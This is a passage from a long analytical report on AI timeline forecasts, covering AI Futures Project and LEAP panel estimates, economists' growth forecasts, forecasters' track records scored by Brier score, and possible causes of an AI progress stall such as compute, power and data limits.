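Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. Between January and April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They changed their forecasts because they had concluded from METR's new task suite and newly tested models that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, down from 5.5.

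Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier, a third of his total revision.

By August the three authors had these dates for an automated coder, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report:

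| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November revision. Lifland and his co-authors took it to mean that AI was already speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. The project responded mostly by doubting its model, while Tadepalli doubts the measurement, in particular that AI caused so much of the speed-up.

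The dates have moved in both directions, which is mildly reassuring because a forecaster who always revises the same way is probably reacting too slowly to evidence. But Lifland's forecast went from a median of 2035 in January to a substantial chance of TED-AI before 2028 in November, and a forecast that can move that far in ten months could also move a long way back.

### How much the definitions explain

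A superhuman AI researcher only has to be good at AI research. A forecaster could expect one in 2027 and still think AI will struggle with law or medicine for decades, so this date doesn't contradict LEAP's.

The TED-AI forecast is harder to reconcile with LEAP's, because LEAP's AGI has to meet a lower performance standard. LEAP's conditions on price, availability and the panel's agreement could delay it, but they seem unlikely to add more than a few years. Someone who gives TED-AI an even chance before 2028 should therefore expect LEAP's AGI by the early 2030s, but LEAP's median expert gives it only about a 20% chance by 2039.

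The disagreement also has little to do with the panel making its forecasts before METR's report. In April, when LEAP's survey opened, Lifland's median for TED-AI was around mid-2033, so the project and the panel already disagreed widely when they had roughly the same evidence.

### The same evidence, read differently

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expect human-level AI late were somewhat more likely to forecast slower gains on benchmarks. But a forecaster can also accept the usual benchmark trend and think it is a poor guide to human-level AI. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize.

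People also disagree about where a trend stands today. The August update included a simple forecast based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 2 means that they work twice as fast. If the excess over 1 grows exponentially, the number of months until an automated coder arrives is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is the uplift today, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 for d. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Other published figures for today's uplift give very different dates from the same formula:

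| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4, the average reported by Anthropic's staff in April | 3.6 months | June 2027 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04, the bottom of that range | 5 months | April 2030 |

Anthropic's staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them, while METR thought its own figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part in its study. Choosing between these sources moves the date by up to three years, but even the lowest figure gives 2030. Anyone who expects AGI around 2050 must also think the trend won't continue, or that AI will still be far from AGI after it has automated coding.

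Tadepalli mainly objects to self-reports of this kind. Anthropic's staff later claimed speed-ups of up to 12 times in informal polls. Using a more cautious figure, Tadepalli had earlier calculated that if AI really made every researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. The figures fit a rule that making everyone s times faster is worth about as much as having s² times as many people. Seven squared is 49, and losing 98% of researchers leaves about one forty-ninth of them.

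Few researchers would accept that trade. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, the median respondent was willing to give up 40% of headcount to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3. The two figures aren't quite comparable, though, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. The speed-up over having no AI must be larger than 1.3. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher, but not nearly high enough to match the polls.

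Even a large speed-up at Anthropic might come partly from extra computing power. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should also give them more computing power for experiments, and that this could explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's own work does. Google DeepMind's return to the front of the field also suggests that AI assistance doesn't decide which lab is ahead. If it did, a lab with weaker internal models should have found it hard to catch up.

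### Bottlenecks and unknown obstacles

Mowshowitz expects TED-AI to follow quickly once AI can do AI research, since the AI would then build better AI. People who forecast late dates usually disagree. According to Tadepalli's summary, they argue that progress beyond AI research depends on things such as collecting data in other fields, which faster AI research may not provide. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but has not examined it closely. If it exists, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and TED-AI could still take many years. Evidence about how fast Anthropic automates its research would do little to show which view is right.

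Members of the AI Futures Project also allow for bottlenecks. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland suspects that a lack of good data would delay an automated coder somewhat. Brendan Halstead suggests that AI's judgment and honesty may improve more slowly than its technical skill, which would limit its usefulness. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead sets a minimum of six months between an automated coder and TED-AI, to allow for steps that must happen in sequence. Lifland expects this period to be shorter than the model's estimate, because AI would also speed up chip design and the wider economy.

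General caution about forecasting affects these estimates as much as any specific obstacle does. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the chances to 60% and 80%. Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model, because doing so had improved his earlier forecast.

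These adjustments explain why the August forecasts differ so much in their late dates. The three medians span 26 months, but the dates for a 90% chance span 40 years. The forecasters still disagree even though they work together, use the same model and see the same data.

Those late dates are also the closest the project comes to estimating the chance of stalled progress. The August forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so none of the delay comes from laws or voluntary pauses. Halstead still gave a 20% chance that no automated coder would exist by January 2035, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that none would exist by October 2070. A long stall or very slow progress could cause such a delay. These figures predate the November revision, which probably lowered them.

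### What economists disagree about

People who expect AGI to arrive late often also forecast modest economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who forecast modest growth also expect AI to stall. The study surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario.

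The median economist expected US growth of 2.5% a year in the five years to 2030, and 3.3% if AI progress was rapid. To find out where the variation in such forecasts comes from, Karger and colleagues split it with the law of total variance. If Y is growth and S is the scenario,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the variation that remains once the scenario is known. The second is the variation between the scenarios' average outcomes. Karger and colleagues then split each term again, into each forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters. For growth to 2030, they found:

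| Source of variation | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

They concluded that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how capable AI will become. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025.

A rough calculation shows why the bottom row is so small. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average and thought it would add about one percentage point to growth. The variance between scenarios is therefore 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, which is only about 5% of the total variance of 2.23. If the economists had thought rapid progress would add ten points, the variance between scenarios would have been 12, far more than the variance from everything else.

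Disagreement about AI could therefore have had little effect on these growth forecasts. A quarter of the economists put the probability of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. If two economists at those boundaries both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, their overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. But the middle half of the economists' forecasts for growth under rapid progress spanned 1.6 points, from 2.9% to 4.5%.

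Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate, where some people expect AI to multiply growth several times over. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme views, and that respondents who imagined "rapid" progress may have had different AI abilities in mind. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts they invited completed the survey, which took about eight hours.

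A forecast of ordinary economic growth is weak evidence that the forecaster expects AI progress to stall. The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet expected growth to stay close to its recent rate. The most common reason in their written explanations was that technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, asked panelists about three scenarios for 2030. Karger and colleagues used the same labels and compared their results directly with LEAP's. They told respondents to judge what AI could do, whether or not anyone had adopted it, and to count an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human. In outline, their scenarios were:

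- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

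The average answers were:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts (expected share of votes) | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| US public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The average probability of slow progress differs by at most seven percentage points across the four groups that Karger and colleagues surveyed. People within each group disagree much more. The middle half of the economists gave probabilities from 17% to 60%, and the middle half of the AI industry and policy staff had almost the same range.

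AI still improves in these surveys' slow-progress scenarios. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes its slow scenario as a plateau at close to current levels, but the scenario includes a system that can do half of all day-long software jobs. That would have been a clear advance on the best systems of summer 2025. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of only two to four hours on METR's tasks, which are tidier than most freelance work.

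By December 2026, the software part of the slow scenario looks out of date. A 50% horizon of 40 hours is far beyond one working day, though it means completing only about half of five-day jobs, not almost all of them. If AI stalled now, panelists in 2030 might see moderate progress in software and slow progress in robotics, and would have to decide which mattered more. A stall that began in 2029 could follow moderate or even rapid progress. The 39% chance that economists gave slow progress therefore includes futures in which AI keeps improving and leaves out some in which it stalls. It is closer to an upper limit on the chance of a stall that began soon after the survey.

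The figures have probably changed since. In February 2026, members of LEAP's panel gave rapid progress higher probabilities than respondents in the economists' study did.

### A share of votes is not a probability

The LEAP row in the table means something different from the others because panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was. The first release of the LEAP report mistakenly described the average answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the mistake.

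Suppose a panelist thinks there is a chance q that 2030 will look slow to most of her colleagues. If it does, she expects 60% of them to vote for "slow". If it doesn't, she expects 20% to vote for it anyway, because people judge AI differently. Her expected share is then

0.6q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.4q

An answer of 28% means q is 20%. But if a panelist expected only 5% of the panel to vote for "slow" in a world that didn't look slow, the same answer would mean q is 42%. A panelist who was certain the panel would split 28/49/23 would also answer 28%, although she would see no chance of "slow" winning the vote.

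The published 28% is therefore consistent with very different beliefs. Some panelists may also have ignored the wording and given a probability, so the average may mix two quantities. Karger and colleagues asked how likely an expert panel was to judge each scenario the best match, so their figures can be read as probabilities, though "best match" still depends on the panel.

### The chance of a deliberate slowdown

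The AI Futures Project's dates leave out deliberate slowdowns. In December 2026, forecasters from the Swift Centre estimated a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, whether ordered by governments or adopted voluntarily by companies, would delay TED-AI by a year or more. Macroscopic Ventures commissioned the forecasts, and Oscar published the results on its behalf in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*.

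The forecasters found short delays much easier to imagine. Some thought that existing safety measures might already have delayed progress by a month. Four forecasters put the chance of the US government imposing at least a month's delay at 25–30%, and four put it at 55–70%. The lower group tended to expect TED-AI sooner, which would leave the government less time to act.

Longer delays depend on whether the whole industry slows down. The forecasters thought this might require government action, perhaps after an AI-caused catastrophe, and they disagreed about how quickly China would catch up if the US slowed down alone. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would grow to two years ranged from 17% to 80%. Multiplying these by the pooled 19% chance of a one-year delay gives a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay.

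Oscar added the panel's pooled forecast to the AI Futures Project's November dates. The average delay was about eight months, and the median date for TED-AI became seven to nine months later. This calculation assumes deliberate pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI is one year away or ten. Oscar suspects it is more likely if TED-AI is further away, since governments would have more time to pass laws. If so, the adjustment is too large for the earliest dates and too small for the later ones. Either way, deliberate pacing explains less than a year of the roughly two decades between the project's dates and LEAP's.

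## How accurate past forecasts of AI progress have been

When forecasters disagree by two decades, their records on resolved questions might help readers choose between them. Most forecasters with track records underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it most. But many of their misses have the same cause, and none of these forecasts has yet been tested during a stall in progress.

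### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose 20 yes-or-no questions resolve, ten of them as yes. Anna answers 50% every time. Ben answers 80% on ten questions, eight of which resolve yes, and 20% on the other ten, two of which resolve yes. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts are useful. Clara sorts the questions as Ben does but is overconfident, answering 95% where he answers 80% and 5% where he answers 20%.

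The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, separates the three. On the questions where Ben said 80%, he was off by 0.2 eight times and by 0.8 twice, which gives 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The other ten questions are a mirror image, so 0.16 is also his overall score. The score can be split into parts:

Brier score = U + C − D

U is f × (1 − f), where f is the share of all questions that came out yes. C is the calibration error, the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and how often those events happened. D is the average squared gap between f and how often the events in each group happened, so it is higher when a forecaster is better at separating likely events from unlikely ones.

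| Forecaster | U | C | D | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Clara | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Superforecasters earned their title in geopolitical tournaments. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.146 for their pooled forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. That skill may not carry over to AI. If dramatic changes happened on 10% of political questions but 50% of AI questions, a forecaster who always gave them a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated on politics and score 0.09. On AI, the same forecaster would score 0.41, worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time.

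Expertise in a subject does not guarantee accurate forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on AI Impacts' first survey, cites a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It suggests that AI experts might do better, because progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular over long periods. On that view, AI forecasts should at least be more accurate than trend extrapolation.

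### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

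| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42. OpenAI's model also reached a gold-medal score. AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) opened with the five young people who got full marks.

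All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss on all of them. The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the superforecasters', which would be overwhelming evidence for trusting the experts if the outcomes were independent. For a typical single outcome, the experts' probability was just under three times the superforecasters'.

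The AI experts' lead over the superforecasters may also be partly due to optimism about their own subject. Climate experts were likewise more optimistic than superforecasters about the technology in their field, but their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

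Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

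An earlier contest had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes forecasts of benchmark scores that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the results on the MATH benchmark fell at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. In the second year, machine-learning researchers corrected their forecasts, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

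### LEAP's first results

LEAP started in June 2025, so few of its questions have resolved, but some can already be judged. When its eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that this was already within the range of the medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

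These forecasts almost exactly match METR's original trend. At one doubling every 207 days, a horizon of 1.5 hours in late April grows to 3.5 hours by the end of December. At the 131-day doubling time METR published in January, it grows to 5.8 hours. Panelists may not have done this calculation, but their medians seem to reflect an expectation that the older, slower trend would return. Even Todd's forecast of 6 hours was too low by November if the ratio between GPT-6 Astra's 80% and 50% horizons is the same as Mythos Preview's.

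Scores on FrontierMath rose even faster. The best score on its three main tiers was 19% at the time of LEAP's 2025 survey. The median expert forecast 75% by the end of 2030 and the median member of the public forecast 50%, while 23% of experts expected at least 90%. According to Todd, AI reached 94% in September 2026, more than four years before the forecast date.

The rise from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% reflects both better models and corrections to the test. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored only about 58% on the old version, and the experts' 75% would have been impossible. Some of the errors may not have affected the official answer, however.

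LEAP's experts also appear to have underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, but the sample is much smaller. In late 2025, their median forecast for the top score on the hardest problems was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A commenter on the institute's report noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast for 2026 was too low by about three problems. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025, which would be eight problems on a set that size.

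### A crowd that was mostly right about 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, had better results. It gathered forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers it had reached through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

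| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
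| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and one was too high. The crowd underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey included an outdated starting figure. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its own models in cybersecurity, 65% in autonomy and 30% in biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to conclude much.

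Forecasters can also overestimate progress on benchmarks. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median of 15 forecasters was at one point 65.7%, about 25 points too high. Their lower quartile, 52%, was also too high.

Todd's claim that "almost everyone" underestimated AI therefore fits the later forecasts better than those for 2025, and some groups of forecasters better than others. The AI Digest's readers expected fast progress and were roughly right about benchmarks, while LEAP's carefully chosen experts were too cautious even though they made their forecasts six months or more later.

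### The famous open problem

The largest miss was on when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave a median date of about 2054, but AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.

If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of one within the first 21 months. LEAP's experts, asked in 2025, were much more optimistic about later years. They gave AI a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. By the same calculation, their forecasts imply only about a 5% chance of a solution by September 2026. Todd, who follows AI closely, had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. He had expected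 a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

LEAP's question may still resolve as no for its first deadline, the end of 2027. Under the rules in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a yes requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. Todd expects formal validation to take up to several years. A forecaster who said 5% could therefore get an excellent score even if AI had already found a solution by the deadline.

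Forecasts of AI's forecasting ability have also expected progress later than it came. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* quotes Nate Silver predicting that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicting one or two. Within a year of that exchange, professional forecasters on Metaculus no longer had a significant lead over a team of the ten best bots.

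### Two scorecards from people who expected fast progress

In October 2026, Todd scored his own forecasts and other people's. In March 2025 he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and predicted what AI could do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. About three of those predictions were on track, and three or four were too slow. Of the formal forecasts he discusses, three fell inside his stated ranges and two were much too low. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

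Todd gives two explanations for his errors. First, AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between it and the old trend. Second, he extended benchmark scores in a straight line when they were growing exponentially. A score that has just doubled from 2% to 4% will reach 12% after four more periods if it keeps adding two points, but 64% if it keeps doubling.

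AI has progressed more slowly than *AI 2027* described. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of each measure with the scenario and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. A year of the scenario takes about 18 months at the first rate and 16 months at the second.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Giving each category of prediction equal weight yields 58–66%, while giving each individual prediction equal weight yields a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress also varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, and its valuation reached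 $500 billion four months later than predicted. The scenario's published graph of the 80% time horizon contained an error. Actual progress was a third slower than that graph showed, but kept pace with the path the scenario's model should have produced.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, which calls for some caution, although they published every prediction and its result in a spreadsheet. Progress at 65–75% of the scenario's pace is slow only compared with that scenario, which is one of the fastest anyone has published. LEAP's median forecasts underestimated progress by more than the scenario overestimated it, at least on FrontierMath.

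### Forecasts that came too early

Well-known people in AI have often been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent claims, five of which it had settled by September 2026. Only one was right, Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The other four were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years
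- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and cautious ones rarely qualify, so a success rate of one in five is weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are in general.

The verdict on Hinton's radiology forecast also depends on how one reads it. Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them. AI Forecast Ledger graded this by the number of radiologists, which grew by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That is good evidence that AI didn't replace radiologists, but it doesn't test whether AI could read scans as well as they could, because the profession could grow even if AI caught up with part of its work.

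Driverless cars have a similar history. One LEAP panelist wrote that Musk had been promising them "for ages" and that the results had always fallen short. The panel's median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030.

Many company leaders' forecasts have not yet come due. In January 2025, Amodei predicted AI systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Altman expected AGI before January 2029, and Demis Hassabis said in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years. Todd found the leaders only slightly too optimistic so far. His rule of thumb is that what they predict will happen in six months takes six to 18 months. Amodei's coding forecast, which one LEAP panelist called "a fantastic dud", may be one of these late predictions. Musk's claim that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025 was further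 off.

Cautious forecasts have been the most accurate about the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. AI use at work has grown a little faster than expected, reaching 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had predicted 4%. The AI Digest's readers, who forecast benchmarks well, overestimated by a factor of more than three how many Americans would name technology as the country's top problem.

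### How many misses are there really?

It would be easy to list twenty forecasts that expected too little of AI and conclude that forecasters are always too slow. This would be right if the errors were independent. If each pair of errors has correlation r, then n of them say as much about forecasters' average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With n at 20 and r at 0.8, the answer is 1.2. Even with r at 0.3, it is only 3.

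The true correlation is unknown, but it must be high for the forecasts made in 2025 and early 2026. FrontierMath, programming problems, time horizons and the Navier–Stokes solution all depend on the same few companies' models and benefited when progress sped up after 2024. Even revenue depends largely on what the models can do. Someone who wrongly expected progress to return to the older trend would have forecast too low on every one of them because of that one mistake.

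However, the record probably counts as more than one observation, perhaps two or three separate surprises, all in the same direction. Steinhardt's contest ended before the speed-up, and experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were already too low. The 2022 tournament also began two years before the speed-up. These earlier misses involved different people and an earlier generation of models. Two or three surprises are enough to justify moving a superforecaster's date for a near-term AI milestone somewhat earlier, but not every forecast, because the same adjustment would have made the Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath and most company leaders' dates less accurate.

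Accuracy on recent questions also gives little indication of whose long-range forecasts are right. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on risks by 2100.

### Five years without a stall

There is even less evidence on the accuracy of stall forecasts, because AI didn't stall in the years the record covers. Suppose that at the start of 2022 one forecaster gave a stall a 15% chance of starting in any given year, and another gave it 2%. The first estimate implies a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of five years without a stall, and the second implies a 90% chance (0.98⁵). The actual outcome was therefore only about twice as likely under the second estimate, so someone who began by trusting the two forecasters equally should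 now give the second a weight of about two-thirds.

A forecaster who allows for a slowdown also looks wrong until one arrives. If she gives a 55% chance that time horizons return to their old trend and a 45% chance that they stay on the faster one, her median lies on the old trend. If the fast trend continues, her median looks as bad as that of someone who gave it no chance. Most of these scorecards compare only medians with outcomes, so they can't be used to distinguish the two forecasters. Her full distribution could be used to do so, and LEAP collects quartiles on many questions.

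Trend extrapolation beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, but it can't predict a stall before one begins, and this limitation doesn't reduce its accuracy until then. Its success is a reason to use the trend as a starting point for next year's forecast, but it isn't evidence of how long the trend will last.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

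## Reasons to expect a stall and reasons to doubt one

The causes usually proposed for a stall are a shortage of inputs, falling returns, ideas that get harder to find, a loss of funding and a political decision to stop. Most of these would slow progress rather than end it. A full stall would probably require either an enforced international halt or several of the other problems at once. A financial crash is the most likely way for several to occur together.

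### Power, chips and data

Models have improved largely because companies trained them with more computing power, and that growth has to end eventually. Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, while the electrical power used for training has grown 2.3-fold a year, a rate no power grid can match for long.

The limit still seems to be a few years away. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that companies could train models with 10,000 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 2030. Power would start to limit growth around then, and other inputs would do so at about the same time or later. The 2030 date is consistent with compute growing fourfold a year, since 10,000-fold growth would then take 6.6 years, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to late 2029. But nobody has attempted a training run of that size, and an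 unexpected barrier could arise sooner.

Some developers may be much further from the limit than this trend suggests. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than five times the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, whereas fourfold annual growth would have given at least 50 times GPT-4's total. Some of these models still advanced the frontier, and Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent gains.

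Progress could continue even if an input stopped growing. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Multiplying this by the growth in training compute gives the growth in "effective compute". The table compares the logarithms of growth rates because test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute.

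| What stops growing | Growth in effective compute | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.3-fold a year | 100% |
| Power | 4.9-fold a year | 66% |
| All training compute | 2.8-fold a year | 43% |
| Training compute and algorithmic efficiency | None | 0% |

The second row assumes that more efficient chips and longer training runs keep contributing 1.7-fold growth a year, which is fourfold growth divided by 2.3. Only the last row is a stall, although the third is probably too optimistic, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute.

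Good training data could also run out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent. If good text ran out and AI-written text proved a poor substitute, efficiency would improve only about a third as fast, through better models alone. Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect this, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models than for the tiny ones they tested.

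### Do larger models still pay off?

Before any other training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, a stage known as pretraining. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. Researchers have found that loss falls with compute roughly as

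L = E + A / C^α

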